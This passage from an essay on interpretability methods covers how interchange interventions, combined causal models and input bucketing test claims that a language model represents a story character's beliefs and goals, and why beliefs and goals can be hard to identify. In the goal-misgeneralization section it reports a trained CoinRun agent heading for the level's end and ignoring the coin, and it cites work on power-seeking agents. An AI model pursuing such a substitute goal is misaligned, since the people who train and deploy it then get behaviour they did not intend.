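| Exchange the two input embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the left one | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the activation function with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

An explanation can thus pass causal tests that a network with a different algorithm would also pass. These interventions are less targeted than an interchange intervention, since they alter a whole embedding or every neuron at once rather than one proposed variable. Swapping a single coset fact between two runs would have been a more demanding test.

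The contrast between the two groups may be less sharp than it looks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks trained on modular addition use approximate cosets, blocks that behave roughly like cosets even where exact ones don't exist. If so, the interventions may have detected something that both kinds of network share. The matrix description also remains in use. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes the learned features in terms of group representations.

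## What if a model fits only some inputs, or several models share the work?

Interchange intervention accuracy is an average over many pairs of prompts, so a score of 0.7 doesn't show which swaps failed or why. At least three different situations can produce such a score:

- The high-level model is true of the network on some inputs and false on the rest.
- The network uses different mechanisms on different inputs, each with its own high-level model.
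- Several mechanisms act on the same input, and the output depends on their combined effect.

A high-level model that passes the test only on a stated subset of inputs is a local abstraction. Constructive abstraction, which allows no exceptions, is stricter.

### A perfect score on two inputs

A local abstraction can have a perfect score and still be wrong about the mechanism. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows this with a system that has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. An inner variable copies X₁, and the output copies the inner variable, so X₂ has no effect on the output. The candidate model is a chain of three variables, each copying the one before. The post matches the start of the chain with X₂, although the natural match would be X₁.

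Suppose we test only (0, 0) and (1, 1). Without intervention, the system outputs 0 on the first and 1 on the second, as the chain predicts. If we set the inner variable to 1 on (0, 0), the system and the chain both output 1, and if we set it to 0 on (1, 1), both output 0. The chain passes every test. But X₂ is the cause of the output in the chain, so it predicts 0 on (1, 0), where the system outputs 1. Changing only X₂ would reveal the mistake, but it would also create an input outside the test set, and the post considers only interventions on the inner variable.

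One commenter replied that an explanation of typical behaviour is worth having even if someone can construct exceptions, provided researchers state the conditions under which it holds, which here would be X₁ = X₂. The post's author answered that this condition makes the predictions correct but doesn't make the chain a good account of the mechanism. Another commenter described how to build, for any finite test set, a second system that behaves the same on that set but doesn't fit the high-level model on one additional input. The author found this unsurprising and concluded that researchers need further assumptions to rule out such systems, and should think harder about which ones.

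A stated condition isn't enough to support the claim about Ruth. If, in every test prompt, the key is where Ruth believes it is, a network that tracks only the key's location would pass a test of Belief. To detect this, we'd need stories in which someone moves the key while Ruth is out of the room.

### Adding three numbers

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) studied middling scores in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, until it could add any three numbers X, Y and Z from 1 to 10 without error. They then wrote seven high-level models, each with a single inner variable P, and used distributed alignment search to look for P in every layer.

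| What P holds | How the output follows | Fit across the layers |
|---|---|---|
| One number: X, Y or Z | P plus the other two numbers | Good up to layer 4, partial after that, none at layer 11 |
| A sum of two: X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z | P plus the remaining number | Partial between layers 4 and 11, best for X + Y |
| The full sum | P itself | Perfect at every layer |

The last row is a trivial model that passes everywhere because it specifies no intermediate steps. X + Y probably does better than the other partial sums because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at Y it has access to X but not to Z.

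A pass for X + Y doesn't by itself show that the network has added the two numbers. If a group of activations holds X and Y separately, copying the group copies both numbers and therefore their sum. Similarly, the apparent entailment variable in the earlier experiment turned out to be a pair of words. There is better evidence that the addition has begun when the models for single numbers stop passing.

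Between layers 4 and 11, every model except the trivial one is only partly accurate. Pîslar and colleagues ask how to interpret a model that passes 70% of its swaps, since it could be mostly right or completely misleading. Earlier studies had looked for the largest set of inputs on which a model passes every swap. Pîslar and colleagues found this too rigid, because a single failed swap rules out a set.

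Their alternative, a combined causal model, takes several models with the same inputs and outputs and divides the inputs among them. On any given input, only the variables of the assigned model are active, and the rest have an empty value. They illustrate this with a made-up rule that assigns inputs by the size of X. If X is at most 3, the network adds X and Y first. If X is from 4 to 6, it adds Y and Z first, and for larger X it computes the whole sum directly. When X, Y and Z are 2, 5 and 4, the inner variable is 2 + 5 = 7 and the output is 7 + 4 = 11. When they are 5, 1 and 4, the inner variable is 1 + 4 = 5 and the output is 5 + 5 = 10.

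The researchers use a search to divide the inputs among the candidate models. For each model, they record which pairs of inputs swap successfully. Starting with the inputs that have the most successful swaps, they add one input at a time to the model's set as long as the average IIA within the set stays above a chosen threshold. They assign the largest set to its model, then repeat the search on the remaining inputs. Any inputs they can't place this way go to the trivial model. They define the strength of the result as the share of inputs assigned to non-trivial models.

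Strength trades off against faithfulness, measured by IIA. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength, while assigning every input to X + Y gives full strength but many failed swaps. At layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the faithfulness threshold was between 0.9 and 1, but not when it was 0.8.

They repeated the experiment with logical formulas such as ¬(¬X ∧ Y), where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". A network could evaluate this formula from the inside out, or first turn it into X ∨ ¬Y, where ∨ means "or". At layer 10 and perfect faithfulness, no single model covered more than 50% of the 64 possible inputs. A model that stores X, combined with one that stores X after any negation attached to it, covered 75%. The best combination they describe covered 88%. At a faithfulness threshold of 0.8, every model and every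 combination covered all the inputs.

The 50% and 75% figures are less impressive than they look, because patches that do nothing could also reach them. X is true in 32 of the 64 inputs, and swapping X between any two of those should change nothing, so a patch that does nothing would pass on all 32. The negated-or-not version of X is the same in 16 of the remaining 32, so a second such patch would pass on those and bring the total to 75%. Only the 88% figure exceeds what these two patches could achieve. The problem is much smaller in the addition task, because at most 100 of the 1,000 inputs share a value of any one inner variable.

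A combined model also leaves many swaps untested, because the search measures IIA only within each set. With three sets of equal size, two thirds of all possible swaps have their base in one set and their source in another. So a combined model of Ruth could fit every prompt to some description of her without evidence that her belief in one kind of story can replace her belief in another.

### Sorting inputs by which swaps succeed

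Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turned the same idea into a diagnostic method. They start with a task, a high-level model and an alignment map, and discard the inputs that the network gets wrong. They call two inputs interchange-consistent if swaps between them succeed in both directions for every variable in the model. They then build a graph in which each input is a point and a line joins each consistent pair. The model passes perfectly on any clique, which is a set of points where every pair is joined by a line. In practice, they accept a set if at least 98% of its pairs are joined, and call it a bucket. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

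Li and colleagues first tested a GPT-2 small network fine-tuned to compute (A ∧ B) ∨ C, where A, B and C each represent whether certain tokens match. The formula (A ∨ C) ∧ (B ∨ C) always gives the same answer, so accuracy alone can't show which formula the network follows. They started with a high-level model that had only the final answer and no inner structure, and found an early site in the network where the answer seemed to be present, with an IIA of about 0.78.

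Sorting the inputs into buckets explained the score. In one bucket, A ∧ B was almost always false, so the answer almost always equaled C. The site held C, which matches the answer whenever A ∧ B is false. A swap between inputs from different buckets shows the difference. Suppose the source has A and B true and C false, and the base has A false and C true. The source's answer is true, so the high-level model predicts "true" after the swap. But the swap gives the network a false C, and A ∧ B is false in the base, so the network outputs "false".

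We can check whether this accounts for the whole shortfall. If A, B and C are each true half the time, such a mismatch requires C to be false in the source (probability 1/2) and A ∧ B to differ between source and base (probability 3/8). Swaps should therefore fail in 3/16 of cases, giving an IIA of 0.81, close to the 0.78 they measured. The model got a middling score because it was right about a simpler variable on most inputs but wrong about the answer itself.

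The other bucket contributes little to the diagnosis because the answer is always true when A ∧ B is true, so no swap within that bucket is expected to change it. The useful information is the boundary between the two buckets, which led Li and colleagues to split the answer into A ∧ B and C. They found A ∧ B at a later site with near-perfect accuracy, then applied the method again to recover A. They conclude that the network follows the first formula. These results are reasonable evidence for that formula, but a direct comparison would also search for A ∨ C and B ∨ C. In the XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues, one algorithm scored perfectly and its rival also passed.

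The second test used a pre-trained language model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. Each prompt lists ten sentences in which somebody fills a container with a drink, then asks who filled one of the containers. The high-level model has one variable, the list position of the sentence the question asks about. If we copy this variable's value from a prompt that asks about the third sentence, the network should name the person in the third sentence of the base prompt.

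Only 24% of pairs were interchange-consistent. The method then put most questions about groups 0, 1, 2 and 9 (counting from zero) into the good bucket and most questions about groups 3 to 8 into the other. Sorting unseen prompts by group number alone gave an IIA of 90% in the good bucket, and a classifier that used features of the network's activations reached 98%. This success is informative because, if the four groups are equally common, the high-level model predicts that three quarters of the swaps between them will change the base prompt's answer.

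In the third test, a cautionary case, Li and colleagues looked in Llama-3.1-8B for a variable that records the language spoken in a city. Copying it from Paris to San Francisco should change the model's answer about San Francisco's language to French, while leaving its answers about the city's country or time zone unchanged. Overall IIA was only 14.3%. Sorting produced a bucket of English-speaking cities and a bucket of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, but the remaining cities scored very low.

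But within a bucket where every city has the same language, no swap is expected to change the output, so a patch that did nothing would produce the same pattern of single-language buckets, with the most common languages first. Li and colleagues took the result as a sign that the method had failed to isolate language in general. Even for English and Spanish, the 98% should not count as evidence that the network has a language variable.

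The five prompts in which Ruth wants to go home would likewise form a perfect bucket for Belief in a network that has no such variable. Before we treat a bucket as a local abstraction, we therefore need to check that the model predicts changes from swaps inside it, and that the membership rule works on prompts that weren't used to find it. Li and colleagues' classifiers provide the second check. Li and colleagues also warn that their models mostly have one inner variable, and that errors could accumulate with several, leaving only small buckets. This could affect Ruth's model, which has two, Belief and Goal.

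Seemingly superficial changes to prompts can matter too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) varied the wording and complexity of prompts for a single task, for instance by making active sentences passive, and searched for a separate circuit in each variant. In 86 of 136 pairs of variants, one variant's circuit worked on the other but not vice versa. In some pairs neither circuit worked on the other variant, which the paper presents as its strongest evidence for different mechanisms within one task.

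*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits built from large components were highly consistent within a task. But removing a task's own circuit harmed performance on it about as much as removing another task's circuit did, so most tasks probably need the same large components. Circuits built from single neurons were more specific to their task but far less consistent within it. Circuits that share large components may therefore still use different mechanisms inside them.

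### Several mechanisms on one input

The failure on middle groups has a more detailed explanation. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied the same kind of task before Li and colleagues did and proposed three ways in which a language model could retrieve an item:

- The positional mechanism stores the number of the group that the question refers to and retrieves the item from that position.
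- The lexical mechanism stores the word in the question, such as a name, and retrieves whatever stands in the same group as that word.
- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer word itself and follows it if the word is present in the text.

A model that reads from left to right needs something like the last kind of pointer, even though it seems redundant. After "Tim loves tea", the model can store information about Tim at the word "tea", but it can't go back and store information about tea at "Tim". If the question is who loves tea, a lexical lookup can't find the name, so the model must have made a pointer to it in an earlier step.

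On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so accuracy doesn't show which one the model is using. Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts to tell them apart. In one pair, the base prompt matches Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, in that order, and the question is what Tim loves. The source prompt matches Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The answer to the base prompt is normally "tea", but when activations from the source are copied into the base run, the predicted answer depends on what those activations contain.

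| Mechanism | Value copied from the source | Predicted answer in the base |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | second group | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | pointer to "pie" | pie |

"Pie" is also the source's answer, so the swap could have copied the answer itself. The researchers tested this with sources whose answer, such as "cod", did not occur in the base. Swapping at the same layer did not make the network output "cod", which is consistent with the swap copying a pointer, since the base contained no "cod" to point to. Swapping one layer later did produce "cod", so the activations at that layer contained the answer itself.

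With 20 groups in the prompt, the positional mechanism alone controlled the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers named an item from a nearby group. The other two mechanisms mattered most in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this mixture in nine models from three families, ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters.

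They then wrote a single causal model in which all three mechanisms contribute at once. If P, L and R are the groups that the three mechanisms point to, the score for group i is

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; P, σ) + w_lex × same(i, L) + w_ref × same(i, R).

N is a bell curve centred on P. Its width σ depends on P and is greatest for middle positions. same(i, L) is 1 if i and L are the same group and 0 otherwise. The weights come from fitting the formula to the network's behaviour after swaps, and w_lex and w_ref can differ between groups. A standard function turns the scores into probabilities.

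For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the network's, on a scale where 1 means identical. The positional mechanism alone, pointing to exactly one group, scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for assigning every group the same probability. Leaving out the positional term reduced the score to about 0.67. Leaving out the lexical term barely changed the score when the question asked for the first item in a group (0.94), but reduced it to 0.75 when the question asked for the third.

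The 0.95 describes averages, so individual prompts may vary more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues performed 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of P, L and R, averaged the resulting probabilities, and compared the formula with averages not used to fit it. The formula is also somewhat too simple, because the mechanisms strengthen or weaken each other when they point to nearby groups. Even so, the comparison clearly shows that one mechanism isn't enough.

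Li and colleagues found that the positional model holds for the bucket of questions about groups 0, 1, 2 and 9. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the positional mechanism is still active for the middle groups, though blurred, and the other two mechanisms add to it rather than replacing it. Dividing the inputs can therefore correctly show where one mechanism dominates while hiding that several act together elsewhere. To see the mixture, we have to compare the whole distribution of probabilities, because IIA measures only the final answer.

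An intervention can also miss mechanisms that act together. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that counterfactual tests miss causes when several are each sufficient for the same effect. If a network held two copies of Ruth's belief and either was enough to produce "drawer", a researcher who tested them one at a time might conclude that neither represented the belief.

A mixture of retrieval mechanisms doesn't imply a mixture of characters. All three mechanisms could retrieve the same fact, that Ruth thinks the key is in the drawer. The coarse claim that the network has a variable for her belief could then be true even though no single mechanism explains how the network looks it up. But the coarse model would still give wrong predictions for some swaps, because the mechanisms can point to different sentences when the source and the base list their facts in different orders.

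### Two goals that agree on every tested prompt

Two agent-level models can also differ only on inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose that whenever Ruth is looking for the key in a test prompt, her sister has sent her to fetch it. Ruth's goal is to have the key in one model, and to bring her sister whatever she asks for in the other. Both models also allow for prompts in which Ruth just wants to go home.

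If Ruth is sure the key is in the drawer, both models predict "drawer". If we copy Goal from a prompt in which she wants to go home, both predict "door". Whenever one model has its key-seeking goal, the other has its sister-pleasing goal, so on these prompts the two differ only in the name of the value. If they also use the same place in the network for Goal, they make the same prediction for every swap between these prompts, and their IIA is exactly the same however many swaps we run. Only a new kind of prompt can distinguish them, such as one in which the sister asks for the torch in the cupboard instead. The first model then predicts "drawer" and the second "cupboard".

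Researchers who train agents by reward have run into the same problem. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the goals that fit how an agent acts in the situations it saw in training. In the video game CoinRun, the agent receives a reward for reaching a coin at the end of the level, so the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

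Looking inside such an agent may not settle which goal fits it. In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent reached a permeable wall 114 times and moved right through it every time. Yet its critic, the component that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. The agent therefore moved as if its goal were to go right, even though its critic's estimates fit the goal of reaching the coin.

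*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing levels" for levels of a game in which the intended goal and a substitute require different behaviour. The prompt about the torch is a distinguishing prompt. Success on such prompts would show which goal better predicts what the network writes, but not that the network contains a variable for that goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines a model's goals by its behaviour, without requiring any internal representation. For the claim about Ruth, we'd also need to swap Goal between distinguishing prompts.

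Each model might fit only some of the results. The network might follow the key-seeking goal in short stories and the sister-pleasing goal in long ones. A combined model with a stated boundary between short and long would then be a fair description. But if we can choose the boundary after seeing the results, we can make a combined model fit almost any set of answers. If "drawer" and "cupboard" both receive a high probability on the same prompt, the cause might be one undecided character or a mixture of two.

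### Claims about a limited set of prompts

If a researcher says that the three-variable model of Ruth holds on a set of prompts, she is predicting the result of every swap between two of them. She can define the set by a condition, such as stories with one person, one object and two containers. Her prediction then covers new stories of that kind, and a single new story can count against it. If she only lists the prompts that happened to work, her prediction doesn't cover any other prompts.

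Her claim doesn't cover other prompts, or swaps between prompts in the set and prompts outside it. It also doesn't rule out other models, because the key-seeking and sister-pleasing models can both hold on the same set. And it doesn't guarantee that the variable is the one she named. As the two-input puzzle shows, another variable that always matches hers on those prompts would pass the same tests.

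Local claims like these can still help someone predict or control what a network does in familiar situations, but they fall short of what we usually mean when we attribute a belief to a character. If Ruth believes the key is in the drawer, we expect the same belief to explain what she tells her sister, where she looks first when she's in a hurry, and why she is surprised to find the drawer empty. A model that passes only on prompts about opening containers hasn't been tested on any of these behaviors.

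## Can the tests separate one set of beliefs and goals from another?

Two goals fitted Ruth equally well on every tested prompt, but a prompt about a torch could distinguish them. Other pairs of agent-level models are harder to separate because Ruth's choice depends on both her belief and her goal, so a change in one can cancel the effect of a change in the other.

### What choices leave open

Suppose Ruth thinks the key is in the drawer with probability 0.8 and in the box with probability 0.2, and finding it is worth 1 to her in either place. Opening the drawer then has an expected value of 0.8, and opening the box 0.2. A second Ruth gives the drawer a probability of 0.4 and the box 0.6, but finding the key is worth 2 to her in the drawer and ⅓ in the box. Her expected values are the same, since 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.2. Both women open the drawer, although the second thinks the key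 is probably in the box.

Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane wrote about it in 1990. A state is a way the world might be, such as the key being in the drawer. If p(s) is the probability of state s, and u(s) is the value of what an action leads to in that state, then

Σ p(s) × u(s) = Σ q(s) × [ (p(s) / q(s)) × u(s) ]

for any other probabilities q that are never zero. We can change the probabilities however we like, rescale the values to compensate, and leave every choice the same.

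Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives a single set of probabilities from an agent's choices only by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. His axioms rule out some exceptions, such as an agent who prefers tea to coffee in one state and coffee to tea in another, but not the second Ruth, who always prefers finding the key to not finding it but cares more in one state. The assumption seems reasonable for a key but less so for health insurance, because money may be worth more or less to someone who is ill. Theories that drop the assumption usually need information beyond the agent's choices to determine the probabilities.

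Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning face a related problem when they watch an agent act and try to infer its reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three sources of ambiguity. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits anything the agent does. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. Finally, two quite different rewards can both make the observed behaviour optimal, as the key-seeking and sister-pleasing goals did.

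Rescaling is harmless, and more varied observations reduce the third kind of ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out which rewards remain possible after an observer has seen several tasks, and suggests combining different kinds of data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the ambiguity that remains even with unlimited data, and notes that some applications can tolerate it. Any reward with the same optimal behaviour as the true one is enough to compute the best behaviour, but not to support a claim about what Ruth wants.

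These results assume that the agent acts optimally, or makes mistakes of a known kind, in an environment the observer understands. An agent that acts optimally in the real environment has, in effect, correct beliefs about it, so the observer only has to infer its goal. Characters in stories are often mistaken, so the observer has to infer their beliefs too.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption of known rationality. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all the agent's skills, biases and false beliefs. The planner turns the reward into a policy, p(R), which is a rule for what to do in each situation. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward and return the policy regardless. Ruth's behaviour therefore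 fits all of these accounts:

- She wants nothing and opens the drawer out of habit.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always takes the action she wants most.
- She hates doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action she wants least.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account would favour these contrived ones, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Any planner and reward that fit the policy must together contain enough information to generate it, and these three accounts add only a few lines to the policy itself. A sensible account has to add much more, such as how much irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also barely distinguishes a sensible account from one in which the person wants the opposite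 and reliably chooses the worst option. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

Part of the argument is less formal, because Armstrong and Mindermann rely on an intuitive notion of a reasonable programming language and give only qualitative reasons for thinking that sensible accounts are complex. They also acknowledge that people often agree about what others want, and conclude that people must share assumptions about rationality that don't come from observation. The more important limit for our purposes is that their observer knows the whole policy but nothing about the mechanism behind it, whereas interchange interventions give us access to that mechanism.

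### Looking inside the agent

Interventions rule out some of these accounts. If we copy Goal from a prompt in which Ruth wants to go home, and she then heads for the door, we can reject the account in which she opens the drawer whatever she wants. But interventions don't rule out an account that reverses the sign of every value in Goal and has the rule for Action pick the worst option instead of the best, because it makes the same predictions.

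Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside seems to help. Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a full house of kings and tens. She loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice matches his bet, which is consistent with two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and expect to win it because of the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence.

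If we could read Alice's program, we might find out which of two versions it is. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet if the chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and matches the bet if the chance is below one half. An interchange intervention can distinguish them. If we replace the estimate with one from a hand that is identical except that Bob played timidly, the first Alice still matches the bet, while the second now expects to win and folds.

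Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest. Suppose we rename "chance that Alice wins" to "chance that Alice loses" in the second program and keep the arithmetic the same. Alice now matches the bet if her chance of losing is below one half. The program now describes an Alice who wants the money and thinks Bob's confidence is a bluff. Her goal has reversed, but she responds to every swap in the same way, much as one gate can be read as AND or OR.

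In that example the belief and the goal both flip, but they can also differ by degrees and still offset each other. Suppose acting on a claim gains g if the claim is true and loses c if it is false. If a character gives the claim probability p, acting is worthwhile when p × g > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently when the odds p / (1 − p) exceed the threshold c / g. If character A has a threshold of 2, and character B has a threshold of 1 but odds that are always half of A's, both act on the same claims.

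| Situation | A's odds (probability) | A's threshold | B's odds (probability) | B's threshold | Both characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | 4 (0.80) | 2 | 2 (0.67) | 1 | act |
| Belief copied from a second prompt | 1.5 (0.60) | 2 | 0.75 (0.43) | 1 | don't act |
| Threshold copied from a third prompt | 4 (0.80) | 5 | 2 (0.67) | 2.5 | don't act |

In the middle row, the character believes the claim is likely under model A and unlikely under model B. The two models still predict the same action, and they will do so after every other swap, because a swap copies only activations. B's alignment map reads the same activations as A's and halves the number. The character acts under A when the copied odds exceed the threshold, and under B when half those odds exceed half the threshold, which is the same condition. IIA is therefore identical for the two models on any set of prompts.

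Constructive abstraction is a stricter test, but it can't separate A from B either. It compares the inner variables too, but through each model's own map, so if A passes, B passes. Distributed alignment search also fails to separate them, because both use the same directions in the same layer.

Giving the characters more evidence does not break the tie. A clue that is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false multiplies the odds by three. A's odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5 and B's from 0.75 to 2.25, so B's are still half of A's. B reasons from evidence as well as A does but started out more doubtful.

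The difference matters for the claim about Ruth, because "Ruth thinks the key is in the drawer" is true of A and false of B in the middle row. *Realism and representations in decision theory*, a draft philosophy paper, takes a similar view of state-dependent utility, holding that representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

### What could break the tie

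We can ask the character how likely the claim is. If she answers "60%", which matches A's odds of 1.5, this favours A. If a swap shows that the activations that determine her action also determine the number she states, that would be better evidence than the statement alone. But B fits as well if she says "60%" while thinking 43%. To choose A, we have to assume that she reports her beliefs accurately. People in stories lie and exaggerate, and a network could learn how people talk about their confidence separately from how they act on it.

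Researchers could also compare the belief with the facts by collecting prompts on which A's odds are 1.5 and checking how often the claim turns out to be true later in the text. If it is true 60% of the time, A's probability matches the frequency and B's is too low. Choosing A on this basis assumes that the character is well calibrated. Training on text prediction rewards tracking such frequencies, which gives us reason to expect an accurate estimate somewhere in the network. But the character may not share that estimate. A gloomy character, for example, could well be less confident than the facts justify.

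The third option is to test whether the same belief explains other decisions, such as whether the character accepts a bet on the claim at even stakes. Where A's odds are 1.5, the character should accept under A and refuse under B. If the same activations influence the bet and the character accepts, B fails as described, since its threshold came from only one kind of decision.

However, B will still accept the bet whenever A does if everything that happens when the claim is true, including the money from the bet, matters twice as much to B. The doubled stakes cancel the halved odds. This is state-dependent utility again, and to exclude it we have to assume that money is worth the same to the character whether or not the claim is true. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about Alice. We could find out what she wants by watching her when she knows Bob's hand, but we already make many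 assumptions when we judge another person's behaviour.

The last of these assumptions, that outcomes keep their value across states, seems the easiest to accept. With each new kind of decision, a defender of B has to extend the same odd preference to another outcome, whether money, keys or a sister's approval. Sincerity and calibration, by contrast, are doubtful for many ordinary characters. Still, we are assuming that outcomes keep their value, and no swap can confirm it.

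### One undecided character or two decided ones

A different ambiguity arises when the network's output is uncertain. Suppose a prompt ends by asking whether Ruth's key is in the drawer, and the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. The character may be undecided, or the network may be treating the text as equally likely to come from a believer, who says "yes" nine times out of ten, or a disbeliever, who says it one time in ten. This mixture also gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so a single answer can't distinguish the two explanations.

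A second answer to the same question may help separate an undecided character from the mixture. An undecided character who makes up her mind afresh each time says "yes" with probability 0.5. In the mixture, a first "yes" raises the believer's weight from 0.5 to 0.9, so the probability of a second "yes" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. But an undecided character who likes to be consistent could also repeat her first answer 82% of the time, and even many samples of paired answers wouldn't separate her from the mixture.

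With a fixed prompt, the network computes the same activations every time before the first answer, and the program draws the word only afterwards. No variable in those activations can therefore record which character the draw will produce. As in Shanahan and colleagues' game of twenty questions, nothing has been chosen yet. But the activations could contain the weight given to each of the two characters.

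We can test for such a variable with a second prompt whose text favours the disbeliever nine to one. We copy the proposed variable from that prompt into the original run before the first answer, keep "yes" as the written first answer, and measure the probability that the second answer is "yes".

| Model | First "yes" | Second "yes" after a first "yes" | The same, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
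| One undecided character who decides afresh | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| One undecided character who repeats herself | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Mixture of a believer and a disbeliever | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

After the swap, the believer has a weight of only 0.1. A written "yes" is nine times as likely to come from her as from the disbeliever, so it makes the weights even again, and the probability of another "yes" is 0.50. The character who decides afresh says "yes" with the lower probability set by the second prompt, 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The answer of the character who repeats herself depends only on the word already in the text.

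A result of 0.50 would show that the network had a variable before the first answer and combined it with the evidence from that answer, as the mixture model requires, but not that the variable is about two people. The same arithmetic would apply to a single character who is unsure of her own opinion and learns about it from what she hears herself say. Looking at actions that suit doubt, such as asking her sister where the key is, would help, because an undecided Ruth has more reason to ask than two people who have made up their minds. That inference again assumes that the character deals with uncertainty sensibly.

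### Internal beliefs about hidden sources

Several studies have found that networks keep probability distributions over the hidden source of a text. These distributions are easy to confuse with a character's beliefs. A network could assign 100% probability to the speaker being a Ruth who is 50% sure about the key, or 50% probability to the speaker being a Ruth who has no doubts about it.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied the question with hidden Markov models. Such a model moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can keep a belief state, which is a list η of the probabilities of the hidden states. After a token x, the new belief state is

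η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another, and dividing by the bottom line makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples is a source that repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who has just seen 0, 0, 1 knows that the next digit is random. An observer who has seen only 1, 0 can't tell whether the source will produce its fixed 0 or its fixed 1 next. In both cases the next digit is 0 with probability one half, but in the first case this is because the source is random, and in the second because the observer doesn't know which of two predictable states it is in. The two cases differ in the digit after that, which is certain to be 0 in the first case but is 0 with probability one quarter in the second.

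A network could predict the next token without distinguishing between belief states that give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and tested whether they keep this distinction anyway. One source had 36 distinct belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched distances between next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). The representation was spread over several layers, and the researchers did not test whether the network used it to update its predictions.

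Shai and colleagues suggest that different users in the training data act as separate components of one source, so a network has to infer both who is writing and what state that writer is in. If so, a good predictor would give some weight to the believer, the disbeliever and people who are undecided, and the choice between one undecided character and two decided ones would be too simple. They also point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same text. The theory picks out a minimal one, which separates pasts only when they lead to different futures. We can use it to identify the distinctions the network needs but not what to call them, so we can't use it to choose between A and B.

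Beliefs about separate parts of a source can also occupy separate places in a network. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), each token combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes. Tracking every combination would take 242 dimensions, while tracking the five separately takes 10, and the trained network used about 10. When the processes were not quite independent, the network still learned separate representations first, although this made it less accurate. This is encouraging for a test that needs separate places for Belief and Goal, but a network may at first separate things that depend on each other.

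*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to two agents who respond to each other. A linear readout recovered the beliefs about each agent almost perfectly. The researchers then replaced the belief about one agent with the belief that a different history would have produced. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way from their unedited values to those of an ideal observer with the new belief. For some other processes, such edits didn't steer the predictions effectively.

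They also prove that any joint process can be presented as the interaction of two agents. This is easy to see if each agent's memory holds the whole conversation so far and its behaviour is whatever usually comes next. Even a monologue fits, with one agent supplying the odd-numbered words and the other the even-numbered ones. We therefore need no evidence to describe a text as a dialogue between Ruth and her sister. If separate places in the network respond to separate swaps, that is evidence that the network divides its predictions in this way, but not that either part has beliefs or goals of its own.

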